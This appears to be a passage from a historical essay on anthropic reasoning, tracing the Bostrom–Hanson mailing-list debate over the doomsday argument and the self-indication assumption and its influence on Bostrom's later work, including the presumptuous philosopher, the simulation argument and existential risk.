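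*Investigations* also gives a case where self-indication plainly gets the right answer. An experimenter anaesthetises 303 people and puts 100 in each of three buildings and three in a fourth, one per floor from the bottom up, then picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. If you wake up, the probability that you are in a full building is 300/303, or 99%. If you then find that you are on the second floor, it falls to 75%, the original chance that the experimenter would pick a full building. The doomsday calculation would give 8%, and you would lose money betting on it. But all 303 people exist whichever building the experimenter picks. Self-indication requires treating people who might never have existed like the sleepers in the other buildings, and the no-coincidence objection is a reason not to do so.

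Hanson could not make sense of the objection and asked how we could assume that we were guaranteed to exist. Bostrom tried a simpler version. He said that nobody points at a stone, says "That exists", and concludes that there are probably many stones, and he thought that pointing at yourself was no better. Hanson replied that if he looked in one place and found a stone, he would expect to find more elsewhere. Bostrom answered that this works only if you did not choose the place because there was a stone in it.

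Bostrom then argued that Hanson had made the same point himself. Hanson had warned in his paper "Must early life be easy?" against inferring from Earth's history that intelligent life usually evolves quickly, since if it had not evolved in time, nobody would be here to ask. He wrote that the four billion years it took were compatible with any longer expected time. Bostrom asked him to suppose that intelligent life evolves on either one Earth-like planet in ten or one in a thousand, and that the two rates are equally likely. He then asked whether the existence of intelligent life on Earth favoured one in ten. Hanson answered "Yes" and saw no inconsistency.

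Pressed again, Hanson explained on 26 August that there are two effects. Let T be the period in which a planet can support life and h the average time life would take to evolve if it had unlimited time. If life actually took about half of T to evolve, values of h much shorter than T are exponentially unlikely. For example, if h were a twentieth of T, the chance of life taking that long would be about one in 22,000. Values of h much longer than T are suppressed only linearly, because life evolves on fewer planets and you are correspondingly less likely to find yourself on one. Hanson said his paper had concentrated on the exponential effect but admitted that both existed.

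Bostrom's charge was therefore partly right. Without self-indication, the evidence does not favor one very long expected time over another, but with it, an expected time a thousand times longer is a thousand times less likely. Two days later Hanson confirmed that this linear effect was self-indication, which in Bostrom's example makes a rate of one planet in ten a hundred times more likely than a rate of one in a thousand. The warning about quick evolution still holds, but the paper's claim about longer times holds only if you ignore the linear effect.

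### Could Hanson have been a rock?

In most of the sixty states, "I" is a rock, which made no sense to Bostrom. Hanson said that his atoms could have formed a rock. Bostrom agreed, but replied that those atoms would not then have been Hanson. Hanson said he could imagine being female, born in 1400, a chimp or a rock, and saw no point at which the variations became unimaginable.

Hanson wanted to include rocks because he thought a list of possible states should follow physics, without giving special treatment to atoms that happen to form an observer. "The universe doesn't know whether we exist, and doesn't care," he wrote. He compared not existing with being dead. If he died in a lava flow at fifty, he argued, the charred remains would be the material that would have been him had he lived to a hundred. Bostrom pointed out that the body replaces its atoms anyway, and that most rocks consist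 of atoms that will never be part of anyone.

Bostrom's most serious objection was that Hanson's view distinguished between physically identical worlds. If Hanson could have been any object, there is one possible world containing only an apple and a pear in which he is the apple and Bostrom the pear, and another in which the reverse is true. Bostrom thought that only a believer in souls could tell them apart. Hanson accepted the consequence. He found it no more metaphysical than saying that he could have been Bostrom, which he thought the doomsday argument required. Bostrom replied that talk of being someone else was only shorthand for what Hanson would believe if he forgot certain facts about himself, whereas the two fruit worlds were "metaphysical in excelsior". Hanson also made the charge of believing in souls, writing in his essay that the doomsday prior is hard to justify without imagining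 souls that wait for God to choose their bodies. Bostrom had used almost the same image about self-indication on 16 August.

The two also disagreed about a calculation with stones. In the simplest version, which Bostrom gave on 28 August, there are two small universes with ten humans each, and a fair coin toss for each universe decides whether it also contains a vast number of stones. The chance that neither has stones is 1/4. Bostrom argued that if you could have been a stone, then finding that you are human makes it almost certain that neither universe has any, which is absurd. Hanson replied that Bostrom was confusing priors on universes with priors on states. If every slot has the same prior, learning that you are human brings the probability back to 1/4, because all the possible outcomes contain twenty humans.

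Hanson's calculation is correct, but it gives every slot the same prior. Before you learn you are human, you must therefore consider it almost impossible that both universes are free of stones, although a fair coin gives this a chance of 1/4. In effect, Hanson was applying self-indication to stones, so worlds full of them gain probability at first and lose it when you find that you are not a stone. The problem does not arise in his original model, where every universe has twenty slots. Hanson concedes in his essay that the approach is hard to use when the number of slots varies.

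Hanson did not need the rocks in the sixty-state model to resist the doomsday argument. Without them, a human at time 4 still assigns the doomed universe a 50% probability. Bostrom told him on 24 August that he could restrict the reference class to observers and still use self-indication to cancel the argument. Hanson was not sure that self-indication could deal with every case of interest, and said he would rather have a method for defining states and priors. When Bostrom asked which cases he had in mind, Hanson named none and said only that he did not know how to draw inferences from such "axioms".

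### Where do standard priors belong?

On 26 August Hanson said, "as forcefully as I can", that standard models of humanity's prospects do not imply that doom is near. He argued that anyone who disagrees must object to the models' states, priors or information, and that pointing out that a person could have amnesia is not enough. He thought Dieks had already calculated what an amnesiac should believe on the usual view. Bostrom replied that Dieks's calculation rests on self-indication, and that only Hanson could say whether he had believed in that before he heard of the doomsday argument. Bostrom thought most people had not, because they gave some probability to both a finite and an infinite universe.

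That is a fair description of what people believe about cosmology, but it is less clear that it applies to doom. An estimate of the danger from asteroids starts from how often they strike, not from what an amnesiac would think. In his closing message, Hanson described the standard approach as choosing a probability distribution for how often destructive events occur, taking account, usually without saying so, of humanity's survival so far. If you then use the same distribution for someone with amnesia, you leave out what that person can infer from being alive.

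He illustrated this with a touring musician who wakes up hung over in a hotel room and cannot remember who he is. Only 25% of musicians have lasting careers, but those who do spend three times as many nights in hotels. Half of the nights that musicians spend in hotels therefore belong to those with lasting careers, so the musician should put his chance of being one of them at 50%. Suppose, to extend the example, that a one-hit wonder makes one tour and a lasting musician makes three of the same length. If the musician learns that he is on his first tour, his chance of a lasting career falls from 50% to 25%, the figure for musicians in general. Hanson thought that the adjustments for amnesia and for an early birth rank cancel in the same way.

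The example shows that amnesia can be informative, but in it both kinds of musician actually exist. Bostrom had already told the list that the doomsday argument fails when a short-lived and a long-lived race both exist, so he could accept the 50% figure and deny that it has any bearing on a single race whose lifespan is unknown. The example therefore supports Hanson's case only if possible people count in the same way as actual ones, which was the point in dispute.

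### The closing statements

In his statement of 30 August, Hanson separated two doomsday arguments. The first is that most members of an exponentially growing population live near its end, so anyone who expects a long future must believe that we are unusual. Hanson granted that people like to think they are special, and that this is a reason to look for weak points in the standard estimates. But he thought it a weak reason to change them, because we are special in some respects and this could be one of them. The second is the amnesia argument. Hanson accepted that amnesiacs who learn that they were born early should become more pessimistic, but he saw no reason to do so himself: "After all, I don't have amnesia."

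Bostrom conceded more in his reply, saying that it was consistent to accept self-indication, that his two objections to it were inconclusive, and that it might even be right. He and Hanson differed about self-indication only in how strongly they believed or disbelieved it.

He still opposed counting rocks among the things you could have been, and added two objections. If you were as likely to be a grain of sand as an observer, it would be extraordinary to find yourself an observer. It is also unclear what counts as one member of such a class. The bacteria in your body might be members themselves or only parts of you, and if only fundamental particles are members, you could not have been a human. The question about bacteria is the harder one for Hanson, whose model avoids it by dividing the world into slots that each hold exactly one thing.

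Hanson answered within the hour that he had left the rocks out of his summary because he did not think they were central. He had been most interested in the doomsday argument's suggestion that a description of the world should include who you turned out to be. He had tried to do this in a way that followed physics, but admitted that the result might not be completely satisfactory. If nobody could find a better way, he would rather go back to describing the world without saying which person he was. He added that he had nothing against anthropic reasoning and had made it central to a paper of his own.

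## How the disputed points entered Bostrom's later work

Less than two years after the list's last debate, Bostrom had completed a doctoral thesis on the questions it raised, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000). In it he thanks Dai, Hanson and Finney for their "invaluable input". He had also thanked all three in his 1997 manuscript. These acknowledgements are good evidence that the list influenced him, but they do not show who contributed what.

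By then the discussion also had a second venue. In *ANNOUNCE*, Dai (1998) had invited the Extropians to join the "everything" list, for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist. The first paper he suggested for discussion was Bostrom's manuscript.

### A name for the rule, and its paradoxes

Bostrom was using the name "self-sampling assumption" on the Extropians list by 27 March 1999. Dai had described a universe of twenty people, ten of whom have the numbers 0 to 9. The other ten all have the same number, a digit of pi too remote for you to compute, and you know only your own number. Bostrom agreed that your number is your best guess for the digit, and said that this followed from the assumption. If you are a random member of the twenty, you are eleven times as likely to have the number 4 when the digit is 4 as when it is anything else. Finding that you have a 4 therefore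 raises the probability that the digit is 4 from 10% to 55%.

The assumption is older than its name. In a 2003 paper with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, Bostrom traced it to his 1997 manuscript, but neither the web version of that manuscript nor his draft of his 1999 paper for the journal *Mind* uses the name.

In April 1999 Bostrom told the everything-list that about half a year earlier he had found paradoxical consequences of the assumption, including apparent backward causation and psychokinesis. That dates the discovery to autumn 1998, soon after his exchange with Hanson. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) presents these consequences as stories about the first two humans. In one, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants, and they firmly decide to have one unless a wounded deer limps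 past their cave.

Suppose the chance of such a deer is ordinarily one in 10,000, and that if Adam and Eve have a child, two billion people will live in all. If the deer comes, Adam and Eve are the only people who ever live, so they are certain to be among the first two. If it does not, their chance of being among the first two is one in a billion. The odds therefore shift from 9,999 to 1 against the deer coming to about 100,000 to 1 in favour.

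Bostrom argued that Adam would have no real power over deer and would just be wrong, as Bostrom had earlier said of cavemen who applied the doomsday argument. Bostrom still found the advice to Adam "deeply counterintuitive", and suggested that a version of the assumption without such results might also defeat the doomsday argument.

### The presumptuous philosopher

In August 1998 Bostrom allowed that self-indication might be right. In his thesis he wrote that if he had to choose between self-indication and the doomsday conclusion, he would lean towards doomsday as "the lesser of two evils". *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, says outright that we should reject self-indication. The chapter repeats the two objections he had taken from Leslie and Parfit and made on the list, and adds one that first appeared in the thesis.

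In Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment, physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers according to T1, and a trillion trillion trillion according to T2. The evidence favours neither theory, but a simple experiment could decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because T2 has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times more likely to be true.

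Self-indication supports the philosopher's conclusion. In the doomsday argument, a low birth rank cancels self-indication's preference for large populations, but in the philosopher's case nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe, so the preference remains. Bostrom thought the conclusion so absurd that it counted against self-indication.

The physicist Ken Olum accepted it. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), he responded to the thesis by asking whether our existence is like being chosen at random for an experiment or like having a guaranteed place in it. An experimenter with a large pool of volunteers tosses a fair coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. If she chooses everyone at random, being chosen makes tails 99% probable, and then learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms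 lowers that to 50%. If she had guaranteed you a place, being chosen leaves the probability of each outcome at 50%, and then learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 99% probable.

Olum argued that our situation is like the random choice, because in that case everybody can reason in the same way. The experimenter cannot guarantee places to a thousand people if there are only ten places when the coin lands heads. Hanson had similarly asked Bostrom how we could assume that we were guaranteed to exist.

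Another of Olum's arguments concerns a sudden jump in the probability of heads under Bostrom's rule. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates some smaller number. If heads creates no one, your existence proves the coin landed tails. If heads creates one person, Bostrom's rule gives heads a probability of 50%, whereas self-indication gives it about one in ten billion. Bostrom accepts the jump. He holds that your existence counts against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers, "but that's as far as it goes".

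Like Hanson, Olum also disliked results that depend on which creatures count as like us. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and heads creates ten humans while tails creates the same ten plus 990 chimpanzees. A human using Bostrom's rule gives heads a probability of 99% if chimpanzees belong in the reference class and 50% if they do not. With self-indication, the probability is 50% either way.

He thought it just as strange that, under Bostrom's no-outsider requirement, humanity's prospects should depend on aliens we could never contact. Bostrom replied that the aliens affect only what we should believe, not what happens to us.

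Olum suggested that theories of very large universes may deserve low priors, which would make the presumptuous philosopher easier to accept. You would refuse to give a stranger one dollar today for a promise of ten dollars tomorrow. You would also refuse if he promised ten million, so your trust in him must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. If a theory's prior falls in the same way with the size of its universe, T1 and T2 end up equally likely.

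In their 2003 paper *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković answered that scientists prefer simple theories to complicated ones but have no such preference for small universes. They also changed the example to two theories, T3 and T4, which describe universes of the same size, but with observers a trillion times denser in T4. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on T4, and the experiment favours T3. The result has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but he started with odds of a trillion to one for T4, so he still favours it by a million to one. He accepts a second bet, and Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that he is "making a fool of himself".

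However, the philosopher loses only because they placed him in a universe where T3 is true. Suppose there were many universes, half where T3 is true and half where T4 is true, with the same proportion of philosophers among their observers. Nearly all the philosophers who made the bet would live in T4 universes and win. The philosopher therefore does well if you count people but badly if you count universes. Bostrom's 1998 defence of the doomsday argument had depended on a similar choice between the fraction of people who are right and the number who are right.

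Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, agreed that the philosopher was unreasonable but denied that self-indication was the reason. He argued that you can make the doomsday argument without knowing your birth rank, using any property that exactly one person has on either hypothesis, such as being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute in April 2002. The chance that you are the person with that property is a thousand times greater if 200 billion people ever live than if 200 trillion do. Likewise, if our region contains the same number of observers on T1 and T2, finding yourself there favours T1 by a factor of a trillion, which cancels the philosopher's preference for T2.

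Bostrom objected that everybody comes from some region, so everybody would have a reason to favour T1. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, also argued that Monton's version fails. If you identify the region only by its features, a universe with far more observers is more likely to contain a match somewhere, which offsets the shift. Monton therefore has to assume that our region is equally likely to exist on both theories, which resembles the guarantee Olum refused to assume for people.

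### A reference class that depends on what you know

The *Mind* paper calls the problem of the reference class "still unsolved". It gives a case in which the choice of class removes the doomsday shift. In this case, only people who think about the argument belong in the class, and for some independent reason nobody will think about it after the twentieth century. Everyone in the class then has an early birth rank whether or not humanity lasts, so having one gives no evidence either way.

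This resembles Finney's last proposal, that we belong to the generation that discovered the argument. Bostrom probably did not get the idea from Finney, because Bostrom's 1997 manuscript already mentions that future people might stop thinking about the argument.

The book's solution has two parts. The first is to sample observer-moments instead of whole lives. Bostrom had proposed this in 1997, when he called observer-moments "episodes". In the book, he calls this version the strong self-sampling assumption. A message to the everything-list in May 1999 had suggested distinguishing a "Strong" version, but the archived copy lacks the sender's name, and it is unclear whether Bostrom took the word from that message.

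The second part is to let the reference class vary with what you know. Bostrom's 2001 paper presents a small-scale version of the doomsday argument, set in a dungeon with a hundred cells. A machine creates one person in cell 1, then tosses a fair coin and fills the other 99 cells only if it lands heads. Before you know your cell, heads and tails seem equally likely. If you then learn that you are in cell 1, the ordinary self-sampling assumption raises the probability of tails to 100/101, or about 99%.

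On the new theory, someone who knows that she is in cell 1 need not share a reference class with people who know that they are in other cells. If her class contains only people who know that they are in cell 1, it has one member whichever way the coin landed, and the probability of tails stays at 50%. Before she knew her cell, her class contained everyone who did not know their cell, and the probability was also 50%, so she can assign 50% both times without using self-indication or making the doomsday shift.

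This undermines the last step of the two-world model that Bostrom had given Hanson. That step put someone who forgets his position and then relearns it in the same class as someone who adjusted his belief from the start, and so assumed that the two must end up agreeing. If the class can change with what a person knows, a person in S1 can consistently give the two worlds equal odds both before and after learning where he is. Bostrom had therefore found a way to reject the doomsday argument without using Hanson's rocks.

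The reference class cannot be as narrow as possible, because cosmologists need a wider one. In a big enough universe, each possible observation is made by someone, even if only because of a faulty instrument. So even a theory with the wrong strength of gravity predicts that someone will measure the value we measure. Our measurement counts against that theory only because such people would be rare, and they are rare only within a class that includes people who measured other values. In 2001 Bostrom said it was "still an open question" whether one principle could both avoid the paradoxes and serve cosmology.

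*Anthropic Bias* offers such a principle but leaves some freedom in choosing the reference class. Bostrom judges the doomsday argument inconclusive because it depends on a choice of class that a person may reject. He still had not found the correct reference class, which he had asked the list for in 1997, but he no longer needed it to resist the argument.

Finney also came to favour sampling moments. In 1998 he had disliked the idea that he might have been born at another time. On the everything-list he later defended a view that treats your present moment as a draw from all moments, with more weight on those that a short computer program can specify. He called this view UD+ASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-sampling assumption". In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) explains why he had moved away from it.

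### The simulation argument

Bostrom published his simulation argument in the 2003 paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" The argument concerns ancestor simulations, in which a posthuman civilisation recreates its own past in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. He estimated that simulating the mental life of everyone in human history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so a posthuman civilisation could run a vast number of such simulations.

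Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, and N the average number of ancestor simulations each posthuman civilisation runs. There are fN simulated histories for every original one. If all the histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is fN/(fN + 1). For example, if one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman and each of them runs an average of 10,000 simulations, the fraction is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

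Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our level fail to become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. The third possibility depends on the assumption that your probability of being simulated should match the fraction of people like you who are simulated. He considered this a weaker assumption than the one behind the doomsday argument, because we have no information about whether we are simulated but do know that we are not living in the distant future.

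Finney made his suggestion in 1996 to explain why we find ourselves at such an early and eventful time. His explanation required posthumans to simulate our era more than any other. Bostrom's argument does not start from our early position, and it leaves open whether any simulations exist.

"Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003) also does not fully answer the objections Bostrom had made to Finney. He had called it naive to expect posthumans to watch our lives over and over, and this objection became the second of the paper's three possibilities. His other objection was that the posthuman audience would outnumber the people in the simulations. The paper's formula counts only people with experiences like ours, so it leaves out the audience. That is reasonable if you want to know whether you are simulated, but it does not explain why you are not in the audience, which was the question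 in 1996.

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom thanks both Finney and Hanson for comments and mentions that an early draft prompted Hanson's essay "How to Live in a Simulation" (2001). His acknowledgement does not credit Finney with the idea.

### Extinction without the doomsday argument

In July 1997 Bostrom doubted that even very good priors could keep doom from being almost certain. His paper "Existential Risks" (2002) still gives a high estimate of the danger but no longer relies on the doomsday argument. He says that the argument may be sound in theory, but that our situation does not meet some of the conditions for applying it.

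In the paper, Bostrom considers specific threats, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, and then turns to indirect evidence, including the fact that we see no sign of other civilisations. On this point he cites Hanson's "Great Filter", the essay that had prompted the list's first debate. Hanson argued that at least one step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads across space must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, we will probably not get past it.

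Bostrom also warns against taking comfort from our survival so far. Even if life dies out early on most planets, observers will find themselves on one where it has not. He adds the simulation argument and the psychological biases that distort estimates of risk, and concludes that putting the chance of an existential disaster below 25% would be misguided.

### Where the dispute stands

Philosophers still disagree about whether possible people should count in the same way as actual ones. They often approach the question through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Researchers wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory between wakings. The problem is whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. Counting wakings, as Hanson counted his musician's nights in hotels, gives 1/3. In David Bourget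 and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, more chose 1/3 than 1/2, but neither answer had a majority. Even a clear result would not have settled whether possible people should count, since someone can count the wakings of one actual person and still refuse to count people who never exist.

The self-indication assumption still has the advantage Olum claimed for it. It cancels the doomsday shift and leaves Adam's chance of seeing a deer at one in 10,000. It also still faces the presumptuous philosopher objection, and it may be less reassuring about extinction than Hanson supposed.

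Katja Grace pointed out in a 2010 thesis that self-indication, the principle Hanson used against the doomsday argument, gives anyone who accepts his Great Filter a new reason to expect an early end. Suppose that civilisations like ours either arise on one planet in a trillion and usually go on to spread, or arise on one in a million and almost always die out before spreading. Either hypothesis could explain why we see no aliens. The second implies a million times as many civilisations at our stage, so self-indication makes it a million times more likely relative to the first. Knowing our birth rank does not reverse this, because each of those civilisations has its own sixty-billionth member.
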